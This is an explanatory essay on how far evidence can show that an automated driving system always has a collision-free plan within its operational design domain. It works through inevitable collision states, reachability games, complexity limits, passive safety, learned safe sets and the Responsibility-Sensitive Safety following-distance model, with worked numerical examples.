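# What evidence could establish that an autonomous vehicle always has a safe plan within its operational design domain?

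## What the claim says

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving without human supervision. The United Nations rules of 2026, as summarised in AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, include perception, decisions, planning and vehicle control in that task but exclude the choice of destination and route. Driverless taxis are the most visible use so far. Waymo, an American operator, says it gives more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

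It is hard to establish whether an autonomous vehicle is safe by testing it in individual traffic situations, because there are so many. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that ten surrounding road users on five lanes can produce about 10⁸² distinct situations, even if each variable, such as position or speed, has only twenty possible values. They propose checking each planned motion while the vehicle drives, so that "a safe plan exists at any given point in time". If that held wherever the vehicle operates, it would be a much stronger result than a good crash record. But it can hold only if several other conditions are also true, and those need their own evidence.

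### What the system does in each planning cycle

An ADS drives by repeating a short cycle many times a second. It first senses its surroundings, using measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners to estimate where the road runs, where other road users are and how fast they are moving. It then predicts where those road users may go in the next few seconds. Next it plans by selecting a trajectory, a curve that specifies the position and speed of the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle itself) at each coming instant. Finally it acts through a controller, which converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. The next cycle starts from fresh measurements long before the vehicle reaches the end of the trajectory, and replaces the remainder.

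Sources divide the cycle differently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides it into three stages (sense, plan, act), with no separate stage for prediction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) distinguishes a "tactical function", which covers perception and decisions such as when to overtake, from an "operational function", which covers continuous small corrections of steering and speed as well as immediate reactions to avoid a crash. An emergency swerve can therefore originate in a layer below the one that plans lane changes, so a claim about safe plans has to cover both layers.

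Pek and colleagues timed their method in a simulated motorway scene with three other vehicles, planning four seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. On a modest 1.4 GHz processor, predicting the other vehicles' motion took 11 milliseconds, planning an emergency motion took 4, and checking it took 1. That is fast enough to repeat several times a second, but a scene with only three other vehicles is easy, and the team had not yet tried the method on a real car.

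### Where the system may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system (ADS) is the stated set of conditions it is designed for, including roads, speeds, weather, traffic and time of day. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never explains what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is. Shakeri proposes listing the attributes of the surroundings, giving each a range of values, and specifying the ODD with statements that are either true or false at a given time and place. A simple specification might have three statements: the road type is motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h.

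If the ODD requires that no pedestrian is present, a driver who walks along the motorway after a breakdown puts the vehicle outside its ODD. A claim limited to the ODD then no longer applies, so the vehicle could hit the pedestrian without making the claim false. The claim is therefore useful only if the manufacturer defines the boundary of the ODD in advance, in terms that an outsider can check, and shows what the vehicle does when conditions move outside that boundary without warning.

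Real ODDs can be very wide. According to a statement dated 14 August, the ODD for both of Waymo's vehicle models includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and in all rain and fog (Waymo, 2026). It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice accumulation. "Widespread" is the kind of word Shakeri criticizes, because it doesn't specify the depth of snow or share of road surface at which the vehicle must stop driving. The ODD is also limited by geography. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, CBS News reported. An earlier permit, described in a California DMV press release, covered parts of two counties, roads with limits up to 65 mph, and rain and light fog only. Each expansion adds situations in which a safe plan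 must exist, so evidence gathered for the old ODD does not automatically apply to the new one.

When an ADS cannot continue, because it has a fault or is about to leave its ODD, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state and usually a stop. UN drafters have begun to change the name. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) uses "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest and probably more accurate for a car stopped in a live lane. Under the European Commission's rules for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself, a system that recognises damage or misuse, for example, must immediately bring the vehicle to the minimal risk condition. A brief localisation error that only makes the car seem to have left its ODD does not justify doing so, and the trip may continue once the system has confirmed its position.

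### The claim in words and in symbols

The claim has two parts. First, in every situation the vehicle can reach within its operational design domain, there is a plan that avoids collisions at all later times, however other road users behave within the stated assumptions. Second, the system outputs such a plan before the deadline in every planning cycle.

To write this in symbols, let *s* be a situation: the road, the weather, and the position and speed of everyone on it. Let *R* be the set of situations in the ODD that the vehicle can reach, *P(s)* the plans that it can physically drive from *s*, and *W(s)* the set of allowed behaviours of all the others together. *E(p,t)* is the ground that the ego vehicle covers at time *t* if it follows plan *p*, and *O(w,t)* the ground that other road users and fixed obstacles cover if the others behave as in *w*. The first part is then:

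∀ s ∈ R  ∃ p ∈ P(s)  ∀ w ∈ W(s)  ∀ t ≥ 0 :  E(p,t) ∩ O(w,t) = ∅

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and the last term means that the two patches of ground never overlap. The second part is that in each cycle *k*, the system outputs a plan *pₖ* before the deadline *dₖ*, and *pₖ* has this property for the vehicle's situation *sₖ*. The plan need not be new. In the scheme of Pek and colleagues, the vehicle stores its last verified emergency motion and executes it if a cycle yields nothing better.

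The formula's "∀ t ≥ 0" sets no end time, whereas the plans that Pek and colleagues simulated ran for four or five seconds. A plan of finite length can meet the condition only if it ends in a state that the vehicle can keep safe afterwards, such as a standstill on the shoulder. *R*, the set of situations the vehicle can reach, depends on the vehicle's own earlier choices. For example, a car that follows a lorry at two metres on the motorway will sooner or later be in an inevitable collision state, from which every possible motion ends in a crash. The claim therefore concerns how the vehicle drives all the time, including when nothing is going wrong.

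### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

Suppose that the ego vehicle comes round a bend and finds a person standing in the middle of its lane, too close for braking alone to help. The person may jump left or right. If the person jumps left, a swerve to the right avoids the collision; if right, a swerve to the left does. For every behaviour there is a plan that works:

∀ w ∈ W(s)  ∃ p ∈ P(s) :  no collision

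No single plan is safe for both of the person's possible movements, and the vehicle has to start steering before the person moves. The weaker statement, that each movement has some safe plan, is therefore true here even though the claim is false. It would be enough only if the vehicle knew in advance what would happen.

Plans with branches, such as "brake, and drive on if the pedestrian turns back", narrow the gap a little. But a branch can depend only on what the sensors have already measured, and in the example the measurement comes too late.

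An even weaker version is common in practice. Many planners predict one most likely motion for each road user and look for a trajectory that avoids it. In symbols, they replace "∀ w ∈ W(s)" by a single *w*. As Pek and colleagues point out, the resulting trajectory is safe only as long as nobody deviates from the prediction. In their motorway scene, the ordinary planner's prediction was that all other vehicles would hold their speed. The emergency motion also had to cover the case in which a car from another lane cut in, so it swerved onto the shoulder. Showing that a planner avoids all the motions it predicts, however often the test is repeated, is therefore evidence for a different and much smaller claim.

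### Three things inside "always"

"The vehicle always has a safe plan" can mean that a safe plan exists, that the system produces it, or that the vehicle carries it out. A safe plan can exist without the system producing it, as when a gap on the shoulder is open but the planner's search runs out of time before finding it. The system can also produce a plan that the vehicle cannot carry out. For example, the planner may output a full stop in 12 metres, which assumes dry asphalt, when the road is wet and the tyres give half the braking, so the car needs 24 metres.

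Pek and colleagues deal with the last problem by calculating how far the car could stray from its trajectory, given sensor noise and disturbances, and checking the enlarged area for overlap with other road users. If the car strays further than calculated, the guarantee no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a related distinction between functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, and nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when everything works. A car with flawless electronics can still crash because its decision logic is bad.

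A vehicle with no safe plan can also come through a situation unharmed, for example because the driver alongside happened to stay in lane. An uneventful trip therefore does not show that a safe plan existed at every moment.

### Three readings of "safe"

Absolute safety means no collision whatever others do. In the formula, *W(s)* then contains every physically possible behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this standard using the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane highway. It cannot stop one of them from steering into it, and a car that must never be in that position has to stay in the parking lot. This argument rules out absolute safety for any ODD with busy freeways, including Waymo's. The nearest equivalent in current law is the European Commission's rule for valet parking, which caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the system to avoid all collisions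 with anything cutting in, crossing or standing in its path. That duty covers only the direction of driving, so it does not apply when another car backs into the side of the parked vehicle.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines legal safety to mean that the ego vehicle never causes a collision, which narrows *W(s)* to what others may lawfully do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want the vehicle to make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. How much this adds depends on what counts as reasonable, and they would let regulators set the numbers that define it.

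An acceptable-risk claim replaces "for every behaviour" with a probability, requiring collisions of a given severity to stay below some rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest one death per 10⁹ hours of driving, compared with roughly one per 10⁶ hours for human drivers. Regulators have chosen a comparison with people. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its regulation on driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News (2026), the regulation requires an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk.

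The same situation can be safe under one of these readings and unsafe under another. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a crossing on a green light at 13.8 m/s, about 50 km/h, while a pedestrian waits at the kerb on red. Full braking at 8 m/s² takes v²/2a, or about 12 metres, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is 10 metres away and traffic in the next lane prevents it from swerving, it will hit them. The vehicle is therefore already unsafe at that distance by the standard of absolute safety, but it is legally safe because stepping out on red is not in *W(s)*. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how often people at such crossings step out and on what a careful driver would have done. Next to a school at closing time, a careful driver would have slowed down well before the crossing.

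So a vehicle can satisfy legal safety everywhere and still hit more pedestrians than a good human driver. It can also meet a target for average risk and still have no safe plan in some rare situations within its ODD. The claim that a vehicle always has a safe plan therefore neither implies acceptable risk nor follows from it, and the claim has a definite meaning only once someone has written down *W(s)*.

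### What has to be true

Six premises have to hold together, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. In every situation that the vehicle can reach within its ODD, at least one safe plan exists. Mathematical proof can establish this for a model of the vehicle and the road, while a test can only refute it, by turning up a counterexample.
2. Other road users stay within the allowed behaviours *W(s)*. Nobody can prove this of people, so the evidence is statistical: recordings of how often drivers brake harder than assumed, run red lights or drive against the traffic.
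3. Whenever a safe plan exists, the planner finds one. Proof can bear on the algorithm, and tests on whether the code does what the algorithm prescribes.
4. The vehicle perceives enough for its plan to be safe in the real situation as well as in the one that its sensors report. Error rates measured against carefully labelled recordings bear on this, as do tests in rain, in fog and at blind corners.
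5. The software and hardware compute the plan in time and carry it out. Engineers can support this with timing analysis and deliberate fault tests, and auditors can check the development process against ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety.
6. The vehicle is inside its ODD, or detects in time that it is leaving, and has somewhere safe to stop. Tests at the boundary and records from operation bear on this, and so does an audit of how precisely the manufacturer has worded the ODD.

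A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, is the usual way to combine such different kinds of evidence. Suppose that failures of each premise lead to fatal collisions at some rate per hour. The total can be as high as the sum of the six rates, so a developer who wants to guarantee at most one death per 10⁹ hours has to hold the average premise to about one per 6 × 10⁹ hours. A proof can reduce a planning algorithm's contribution to zero in theory, but it doesn't change how often pedestrians step into the road on a red light.

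## Situations in which no safe plan exists

The first of the six premises is that a safe plan exists in every situation the vehicle can reach. Roboticists described a large class of counterexamples more than twenty years ago.

### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced the idea of a state in which a robot will crash whatever it does, even if it is not yet touching anything. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall.

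Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, states the definition formally. Let *s* be the state of the robot (its position, heading and speed), Φ the set of all control inputs that it can apply from now on, and *φ(s,t)* the state that it reaches at time *t* under the input *φ*. Then *s* is an inevitable collision state exactly when:

∀ φ ∈ Φ  ∃ t ≥ 0 :  φ(s,t) is a collision state at time t

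The definition of an inevitable collision state takes the future motion of everything else as given, so it corresponds to a single behaviour *w* in the formula for a safe plan. The car that meets the pedestrian in the bend has no safe plan, but it is not in an inevitable collision state, because whichever way the pedestrian jumps, some swerve would avoid a collision. Inevitable collision states are therefore only some of the situations without a safe plan, though they are the clearest.

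Fraichard derives three criteria for safe motion from the example of a robot that moves along a line. A car that drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s² can serve as a numerical example.

- The planner must model the car's own dynamics. Stopping from speed *v* with braking *a* takes *v²/2a*, here 39 metres. A planner that ignores this could steer the car to an empty spot 20 metres from a wall, and the car would then hit the wall.
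- It must model how other objects will move. If an object approaches at speed *v_b*, the car has to stop and then reverse until it is moving as fast as the object. The distance it needs grows to *(v + v_b)²/2a*, or 156 metres if both move at 25 m/s.
- It must reason over an unlimited time. A planner that looks one second ahead finds nothing wrong with a collision that is due in 1.3 seconds. A longer horizon doesn't solve this in general, because the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future. Among stationary obstacles, though, it is enough to look ahead as far as the car's stopping time.

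Fraichard then checked robots that were already working among people. Rackham, a guide in a Toulouse museum, treated moving visitors as stationary. Three other tour-guide robots, Minerva, Rhino and Robox, did the same but allowed for braking distance. An automated wheelchair that drove through the concourse of Ulm's central station took people's velocities into account but ignored any collision beyond a fixed horizon. Each robot violated at least one criterion, yet none had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the people were avoiding the robots. If so, the robots' safety records reflect the behavior of the people around them more than the quality of the robots' planning.

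### An oncoming car at 60 metres

Suppose that the ego vehicle is on a two-lane rural road with a barrier on each side. A lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car behind the lorry pulls out to overtake and enters the ego vehicle's lane 60 metres ahead. Both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The lorry and the barriers leave no room to swerve, so the ego vehicle can only brake. If it brakes at 8 m/s² without any delay, and the other driver neither slows down nor pulls back, the gap in metres after *t* seconds is:

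60 − 50t + 4t²

The gap between the cars reaches zero after about 1.3 seconds. The ego vehicle is still moving at about 14 m/s, and the cars collide at a closing speed of 39 m/s. Braking less hard makes the collision happen sooner. Even if the other driver also brakes at 8 m/s² from the same instant, the cars still collide, at about 12 m/s each, because their stopping distances add up to 78 metres.

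The ego vehicle may have driven faultlessly up to that point. One second earlier, the oncoming car was 110 metres away and in its proper lane. Whether a safe plan existed then depends on *W(s)*, the set of behaviours by other road users that the claim allows for. If *W(s)* includes pulling out at any moment, the ego vehicle had no safe plan then either. It would also have none whenever it met any other oncoming car, since that car could cross the centre line at a distance of 10 metres instead of 60.

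So the literal claim that a collision-free plan always exists, whatever others do, is false in open traffic, both on an ordinary rural road and on the crowded highway that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described. A developer can make the claim true again by excluding such overtaking from *W(s)*, but the vehicle still has no plan when somebody does it. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022), a paper from the self-driving company QCraft, also sets aside collisions caused purely by another driver's malice, because the automated vehicle cannot rule them out on its own.

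### Computing which states can stay safe

If the vehicle has no safe plan from some states, the exact remedy is to work out which states those are and never enter them. The remaining states form the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the vehicle can avoid collisions forever. It is the largest collision-free set that is controlled invariant, which means that from every state in the set, the vehicle has some control that keeps it in the set.

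For example, suppose a car is at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking deceleration *a*. The states with *d ≥ v²/2a* form a controlled invariant set. Under full braking, *d* and the stopping distance *v²/2a* both shrink at rate *v*, so the inequality still holds when the car stops.

For less simple cases engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats driving as a game. The ego vehicle chooses its steering and acceleration to keep its smallest future clearance as large as possible, while the other road users choose theirs to make it as small as possible. Let *x* be the joint state of everybody on the road and *l(x)* the current clearance, which is negative when two bodies overlap. The value of the game is:

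V(x) = max (over ego strategies)  min (over others' behaviours)  min (over t ≥ 0)  l(x(t))

The ego vehicle can stay collision-free if *V(x)* is zero or more, but the others can force a collision if it is negative. A solver typically finds *V* on a grid of states. It starts with *V = l* and repeatedly sets the value at each grid point to the smaller of the present clearance and the best value the ego vehicle can secure one time step later against the others' worst move. Once the values stop changing, they hold for an unlimited horizon.

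For the car and the wall, *V* can be calculated without a grid, as *V = d − v²/2a*. At 25 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, *V* is 21 metres, the distance left between the car and the wall after the car stops. If an oncoming car replaces the wall, *V* is 60 − 156 = −96 metres, even on the optimistic assumption that the ego vehicle could reverse at 25 m/s.

This game is in one respect easier for the ego vehicle than the claim under examination, because a player may react, whereas a safe plan is a single motion that must work against every behaviour. Da gives the example of an automated vehicle that wants to overtake a slower car in the next lane. That car might change lanes, so within a few seconds the region it could reach covers both lanes, and no fixed trajectory past it is safe. But the slow car cannot block both lanes at once, so one stays open. Da therefore certifies a strategy, which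 assigns one trajectory to each possible future. If two futures look the same up to some moment, their trajectories must also be the same until then, and for as long afterwards as the sensors need to notice the difference. Da proves that a vehicle following such a strategy avoids collisions in every future that the strategy covers. The proof depends on continued sensing, as Da acknowledges. If the vehicle stops sensing after making its plan, it needs a fixed trajectory that avoids collisions in every possible future, and there may not be one.

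Even computing *V* exactly would not establish that the vehicle always has a safe plan. *V* identifies only which states are safe for a given *W(s)*. If oncoming drivers may do anything, *V* is above zero in hardly any state where the ego vehicle is moving at normal speed on a two-way road. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* similarly concludes that robots cannot in general be kept safe forever among moving obstacles, though it achieves this in two special cases.

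### What the computation costs

The computation and memory that grid methods need grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, computed the value function for one simulated car with four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed). Their grid of 50 × 50 × 50 × 30 has 3.75 million points. For two such cars and 50 values per variable, the grid would have 39 trillion points, and storing one four-byte number at each would take about 156 terabytes. Using only the cars' relative positions removes some variables, but the grid for a junction with ten road users would still be far too large. The value function also depends on the obstacles, so each new scene requires a new calculation. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations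 for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation at Technische Universität Berlin, considers this calculation too computationally demanding to repeat while a robot moves through unfamiliar surroundings.

A cleverer method than a grid might do better, but complexity theory sets some limits on the improvement. In *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Reif and Sharir (1994) studied how to move a body between obstacles whose paths the planner knows completely in advance. In three dimensions, with rotating obstacles and a limit on the body's speed, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if the body is a single disc. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. Reif and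 Sharir proved PSPACE-hardness by simulating a computer with moving parts. Rotating half-discs push the disc through a system of tubes, and the time at which it returns to its starting point encodes the state of the computation.

No road meets those exact conditions, and the difficulty of planning depends on them. Reif and Sharir found a polynomial-time algorithm for a polygon that moves in two dimensions without turning, at limited speed, among a constant number of convex obstacles that each keep a fixed velocity and don't rotate. A road is nearly two-dimensional, but cars turn, need time to brake and are driven by people whose paths the planner doesn't know, so neither theorem establishes how hard it is to plan for a motorway.

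The case in which the obstacle reacts is closer to the game against other drivers. In *Continuous Alternation*, Reif and Tate (1993) studied a pursuit in three dimensions with fixed obstacles and two moving bodies, each with a speed limit but no limit on acceleration. Deciding whether the evader can reach its goal is exponential-time hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and this conclusion depends on no unproved assumption. However, if the evader has a winning strategy that always keeps it at least a distance ε from the pursuer and all obstacles, their algorithm can find a winning strategy in time polynomial in *n*/ε, where *n* is the length of the obstacles' description. The algorithm also covers limits on acceleration, which a model of a car needs. For some kinds of limit, the evader has to exceed its permitted speed and acceleration slightly.

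*Lower bounds for motion planning* (LaValle, 2020) advises care in interpreting hardness results. Capping the number of dimensions at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ makes general motion planning formally polynomial but has no practical value, while narrower problems without the bizarre constructions used in hardness proofs may have efficient algorithms. For automated driving, the hardness results are a reason to keep a margin and to distrust any claim that a planner can find every safe plan in every scene, but they don't show that planning on ordinary roads is infeasible.

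### Weaker guarantees

Even if a planner cannot guarantee that a vehicle will avoid every collision, it might still guarantee that the vehicle will be stationary when one happens. Roboticists call this passive safety. An abstract on the website of Inria, France's national computer science research institute, describes a collision-avoidance scheme called PassAvoid that provides passive safety. At every time step, it chooses a control that keeps the robot out of a modified class of inevitable collision states. Passive safety makes prediction much easier because the planner has to look ahead only until the vehicle has stopped, which takes 3.1 seconds when braking at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s.

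In the overtaking example, the ego vehicle needs 39 metres to stop and the oncoming car covers 78 metres in that time, so passive safety requires a gap of 117 metres. With a gap of only 60 metres, passive safety holds if the ego vehicle was travelling at no more than about 15 m/s when the other car pulled out. If an oncoming car might cross over 10 metres away, the limit is 3 m/s, a jogging pace. Even passive safety on a two-way road therefore depends on assuming that oncoming drivers mostly keep to their side.

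Under this guarantee, the other car may still hit the stationary ego vehicle at its full 25 m/s. The passengers are protected only in that their own car's speed doesn't add to the impact. The guarantee also doesn't restrict where the vehicle stops, so stopping in the middle of a level crossing satisfies it just as stopping on the shoulder does.

Passive friendly safety also requires that when the ego vehicle has stopped, the others still have room to stop before they reach it. In the example, the other car needs a further 39 metres to brake, which brings the gap to 156 metres, plus 25 metres for every second its driver takes to react. Nobody is hurt if that driver notices in time and the car's brakes are in good condition, but the ego vehicle controls neither. The ego vehicle also has to drive more slowly or keep further away than passive safety requires.

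In a crowd, the set of possible inevitable collision states is often so large that a robot has to keep stopping. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) instead estimates the probability of a collision from each state, allowing for people's possible reactions to the robot, and lets the robot proceed if that probability is acceptable. The robot can move more freely, but the result supports a claim that the risk is acceptable, not that a safe plan always exists.

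### Learned and approximate safe sets

Recent methods are designed to keep the value function without using the grid, usually by training a neural network to approximate the function. The examples below come from simulations, laboratory robots and drones, so their success rates don't apply to road traffic. They can still show how much of a mathematical guarantee remains after the approximation.

Wang and colleagues built a controller that plans only a fraction of a second ahead and accepts a plan only if it ends in a state with *V ≥ 0*. They proved that if the robot starts in a safe state and nothing disturbs it, the controller will always find another acceptable plan. Their version of the game has obstacles but no opponent. With the value function computed on a grid, the simulated car succeeded in every trial at planning horizons of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and in 99% of trials at 0.4 seconds.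 Without the end condition, the same controller succeeded in 80%, 90% and 98% of trials at the same horizons. The one failed trial with the end condition is inconsistent with the proof, and may have happened because the grid only approximates the value function between its points.

A robot arm's twelve state variables were too many for the grid, so the team used a learned value function instead. With the end condition, the arm avoided failure in 11 of 15 trials, compared with 3 of 15 without it. The improvement is clear, but the arm was still far from always safe, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no formal guarantee when the value function is learned.

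Derajić preserves one part of the guarantee by construction. *V* can never exceed the present clearance *l*, so it equals *l* minus a correction that is zero or more. In the wall example, the correction is the stopping distance *v²/2a*. Derajić computes *l* directly and trains the network to supply only the correction, so even a badly performing network can't classify a position inside a represented obstacle as safe. But the network can still underestimate the correction. If it returned 10 metres instead of 39 for a car at 25 m/s, a state 20 metres from the wall would count as safe although the crash was already inevitable. The remaining guarantee is therefore only what an ordinary collision check already provides, and it doesn't cover obstacles that the sensors missed. Derajić reports better collision avoidance than the comparison methods in simulations and on real ground and aerial robots,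 and extends the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables. These results suggest that the method is useful, but they don't prove that every state it classifies as safe is safe.

In *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025), a drone flying among people calculates the region it could reach at each coming time step and the region a person's body could reach, instead of learning the safe set. It rejects any control input that would leave its own region entirely within the person's, because it would then have no escape. To keep the calculation fast, the drone checks each part of the body separately. This is exact for the next time step. At later steps, the drone's region could extend beyond the region of each body part but still lie within those regions combined, so Schaefer and colleagues describe the later checks as look-ahead conditions and not as a certificate.

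Even if the drone checked the whole body at once, an escape position at each future time wouldn't guarantee a continuous flight path through such positions, because the only way to the position at two seconds may lead through a person at one second. The formal guarantee of *HumanHalo* deals with this problem by assumption. It holds if people stay within stated limits on speed and acceleration, the drone's model and observations are exact, and the planning problem continues to have a solution. For an automated vehicle, that last condition is a large part of what the evidence would have to establish.

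## What must be assumed about other road users

A plan that avoids collisions under every behaviour in *W(s)* still does so after a developer removes a behaviour from the set, so the number of safe plans can only stay the same or grow. On the two-lane road with barriers, for example, staying in lane becomes a safe plan once *W(s)* contains only behaviours in which other drivers keep to their own side.

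### A safe following distance

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care to avoid harming others. Its simplest rule is that a driver must not hit the car in front.

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car in a single lane, and the lead car may brake hard at any moment. The smallest safe gap between the bumpers is:

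d = max { 0,  v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f }

- *v_r* is the speed of the rear car, here the ego vehicle, and *v_f* the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the response time, from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until the ego vehicle brakes.
- *a* is the ego vehicle's greatest possible acceleration during the response time, since it might have been speeding up.
- *b_r* is the braking that the ego vehicle is certain to achieve.
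- *b_f* is the hardest braking that the model allows for the lead car.

The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the lead car's stopping distance, which the ego vehicle can also use.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, ego acceleration of 2 m/s², ego braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. If the ego vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², the third term grows to 112.7 metres and the gap to about 86 metres.

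If the developer sets this parameter wrongly, the ego vehicle can crash even when its software follows the formula exactly. Suppose it keeps the 58-metre gap because its software assumes it can brake at 4 m/s², but the road allows only 3 m/s². In the worst case that the formula covers, the ego vehicle hits the stopped lead car at 13 m/s, or 47 km/h.

### Why obeying the rule is enough

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*, and the ego vehicle must then make a proper response. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b_r* or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off.

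The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is an induction over time. The ego vehicle starts from rest in a situation that is not dangerous, because the rule forbids it to set off in a dangerous one. It cannot hit the lead car while the gap is safe, so a collision could only happen after the gap shrinks to *d*. The proper response begins at that moment. The formula defines *d* as the distance this response needs if the lead car brakes as hard as allowed, so the response ends without contact. Either the gap is then safe again, or the ego vehicle is stationary and waits until the gap is safe. The same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. The induction therefore covers an unlimited time, although the ego vehicle never has to calculate further ahead than one stop.

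The argument also extends to many cars, because the ego vehicle can consider each one separately. Each neighbour sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest limit. This works only if the duties never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car in a queue might have to accelerate and brake at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore give the duty to the rear car alone. As a result, the model gives no guarantee about the driver behind the ego vehicle, who may fail to brake.

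Two cars on the same road can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS defines a safe distance for each direction, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. On the rural road, the ego vehicle and the overtaking car are both travelling at 25 m/s. For oncoming cars, the safe lengthwise distance is the distance both need to stop. This is about 152 metres, given the response time and acceleration used above and braking of 4 m/s² for the car in its own lane and 8 m/s² for the car on the wrong side. The two cars were already closer than that before the overtaking began, so only the sideways distance kept the situation safe. When the other driver pulls out, the sideways distance becomes unsafe, and the proper response is for that driver to stop moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all cars respond properly, there are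 no collisions on roads where all lanes have the same geometry. They extend the definitions to junctions, where lanes cross or merge, by giving one route priority.

If another driver doesn't respond properly, a further rule requires the ego vehicle to evade them if it can do so without endangering anyone else. It may plan this manoeuvre by assuming only that the other driver will carry on as at present, instead of allowing for every behaviour in *W(s)*. The rule will prevent some crashes, but it adds nothing to the proof. At 60 metres, with barriers on both sides, no such manoeuvre exists.

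### Computing everywhere another road user could be

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich assume limits on each road user's motion and compute every place it could reach within those limits. Pek and colleagues define the reachable set at time *t* as all the states (position, speed and heading) that a road user can be in at that time, given some uncertainty about its present state. The occupancy set is all the ground its body could cover in those states, and a safe plan has to stay clear of it.

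Pek and colleagues assume that other vehicles keep their acceleration and braking below a maximum, don't reverse in a lane, stop accelerating at a set top speed, and change only into lanes with the same direction of travel.

For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² will have moved between 21 and 29 metres after one second, a spread of 8 metres. After three seconds the spread is 72 metres, from 39 to 111. A top speed of 30 m/s reduces the far end to 88 metres. The ban on reversing fixes the near end at 39 metres once the car has stopped, and the lane rule keeps the set out of oncoming lanes. The computed sets may include places that the car can't reach, but they include every place that it can reach under the assumptions.

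When a road user breaks one of the assumptions, the software drops it for that road user alone. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a web page about the Munich group's prediction tool, the road user's occupancy set then grows and the ego vehicle has less room to drive in. This response is sensible, but it comes only after the assumption has been broken. When the overtaking car crosses the centre line 60 metres ahead, the ego vehicle stops assuming that the car will stay in its lane, but every plan the ego vehicle has ready at that moment relied on that assumption.

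This approach aims at legal safety, so it protects against everything that other road users may lawfully do. According to Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, one advantage is that if a collision occurs, the developer can show that somebody else broke the traffic rules. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because one of the four assumptions, a limit on how hard other vehicles accelerate and brake, isn't a traffic rule. Pek and colleagues set this limit to 8 m/s² in their simulations. A driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child breaks no traffic rule, but the proof no longer applies.

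### What IEEE 2846 settles

The engineering society IEEE published a standard on behavioural assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to the working group's web page (*WG*), the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour for a number of scenarios. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build models such as RSS. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

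The working group's presentation from shortly before publication, IEEE (2022), covers seven scenarios, including following another road user, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing a junction. Each has a table of the quantities that need a limit. For instance, when the ego vehicle follows another vehicle, the developer has to assume a maximum for the lead vehicle's braking, which the table gives as a symbol without a number.

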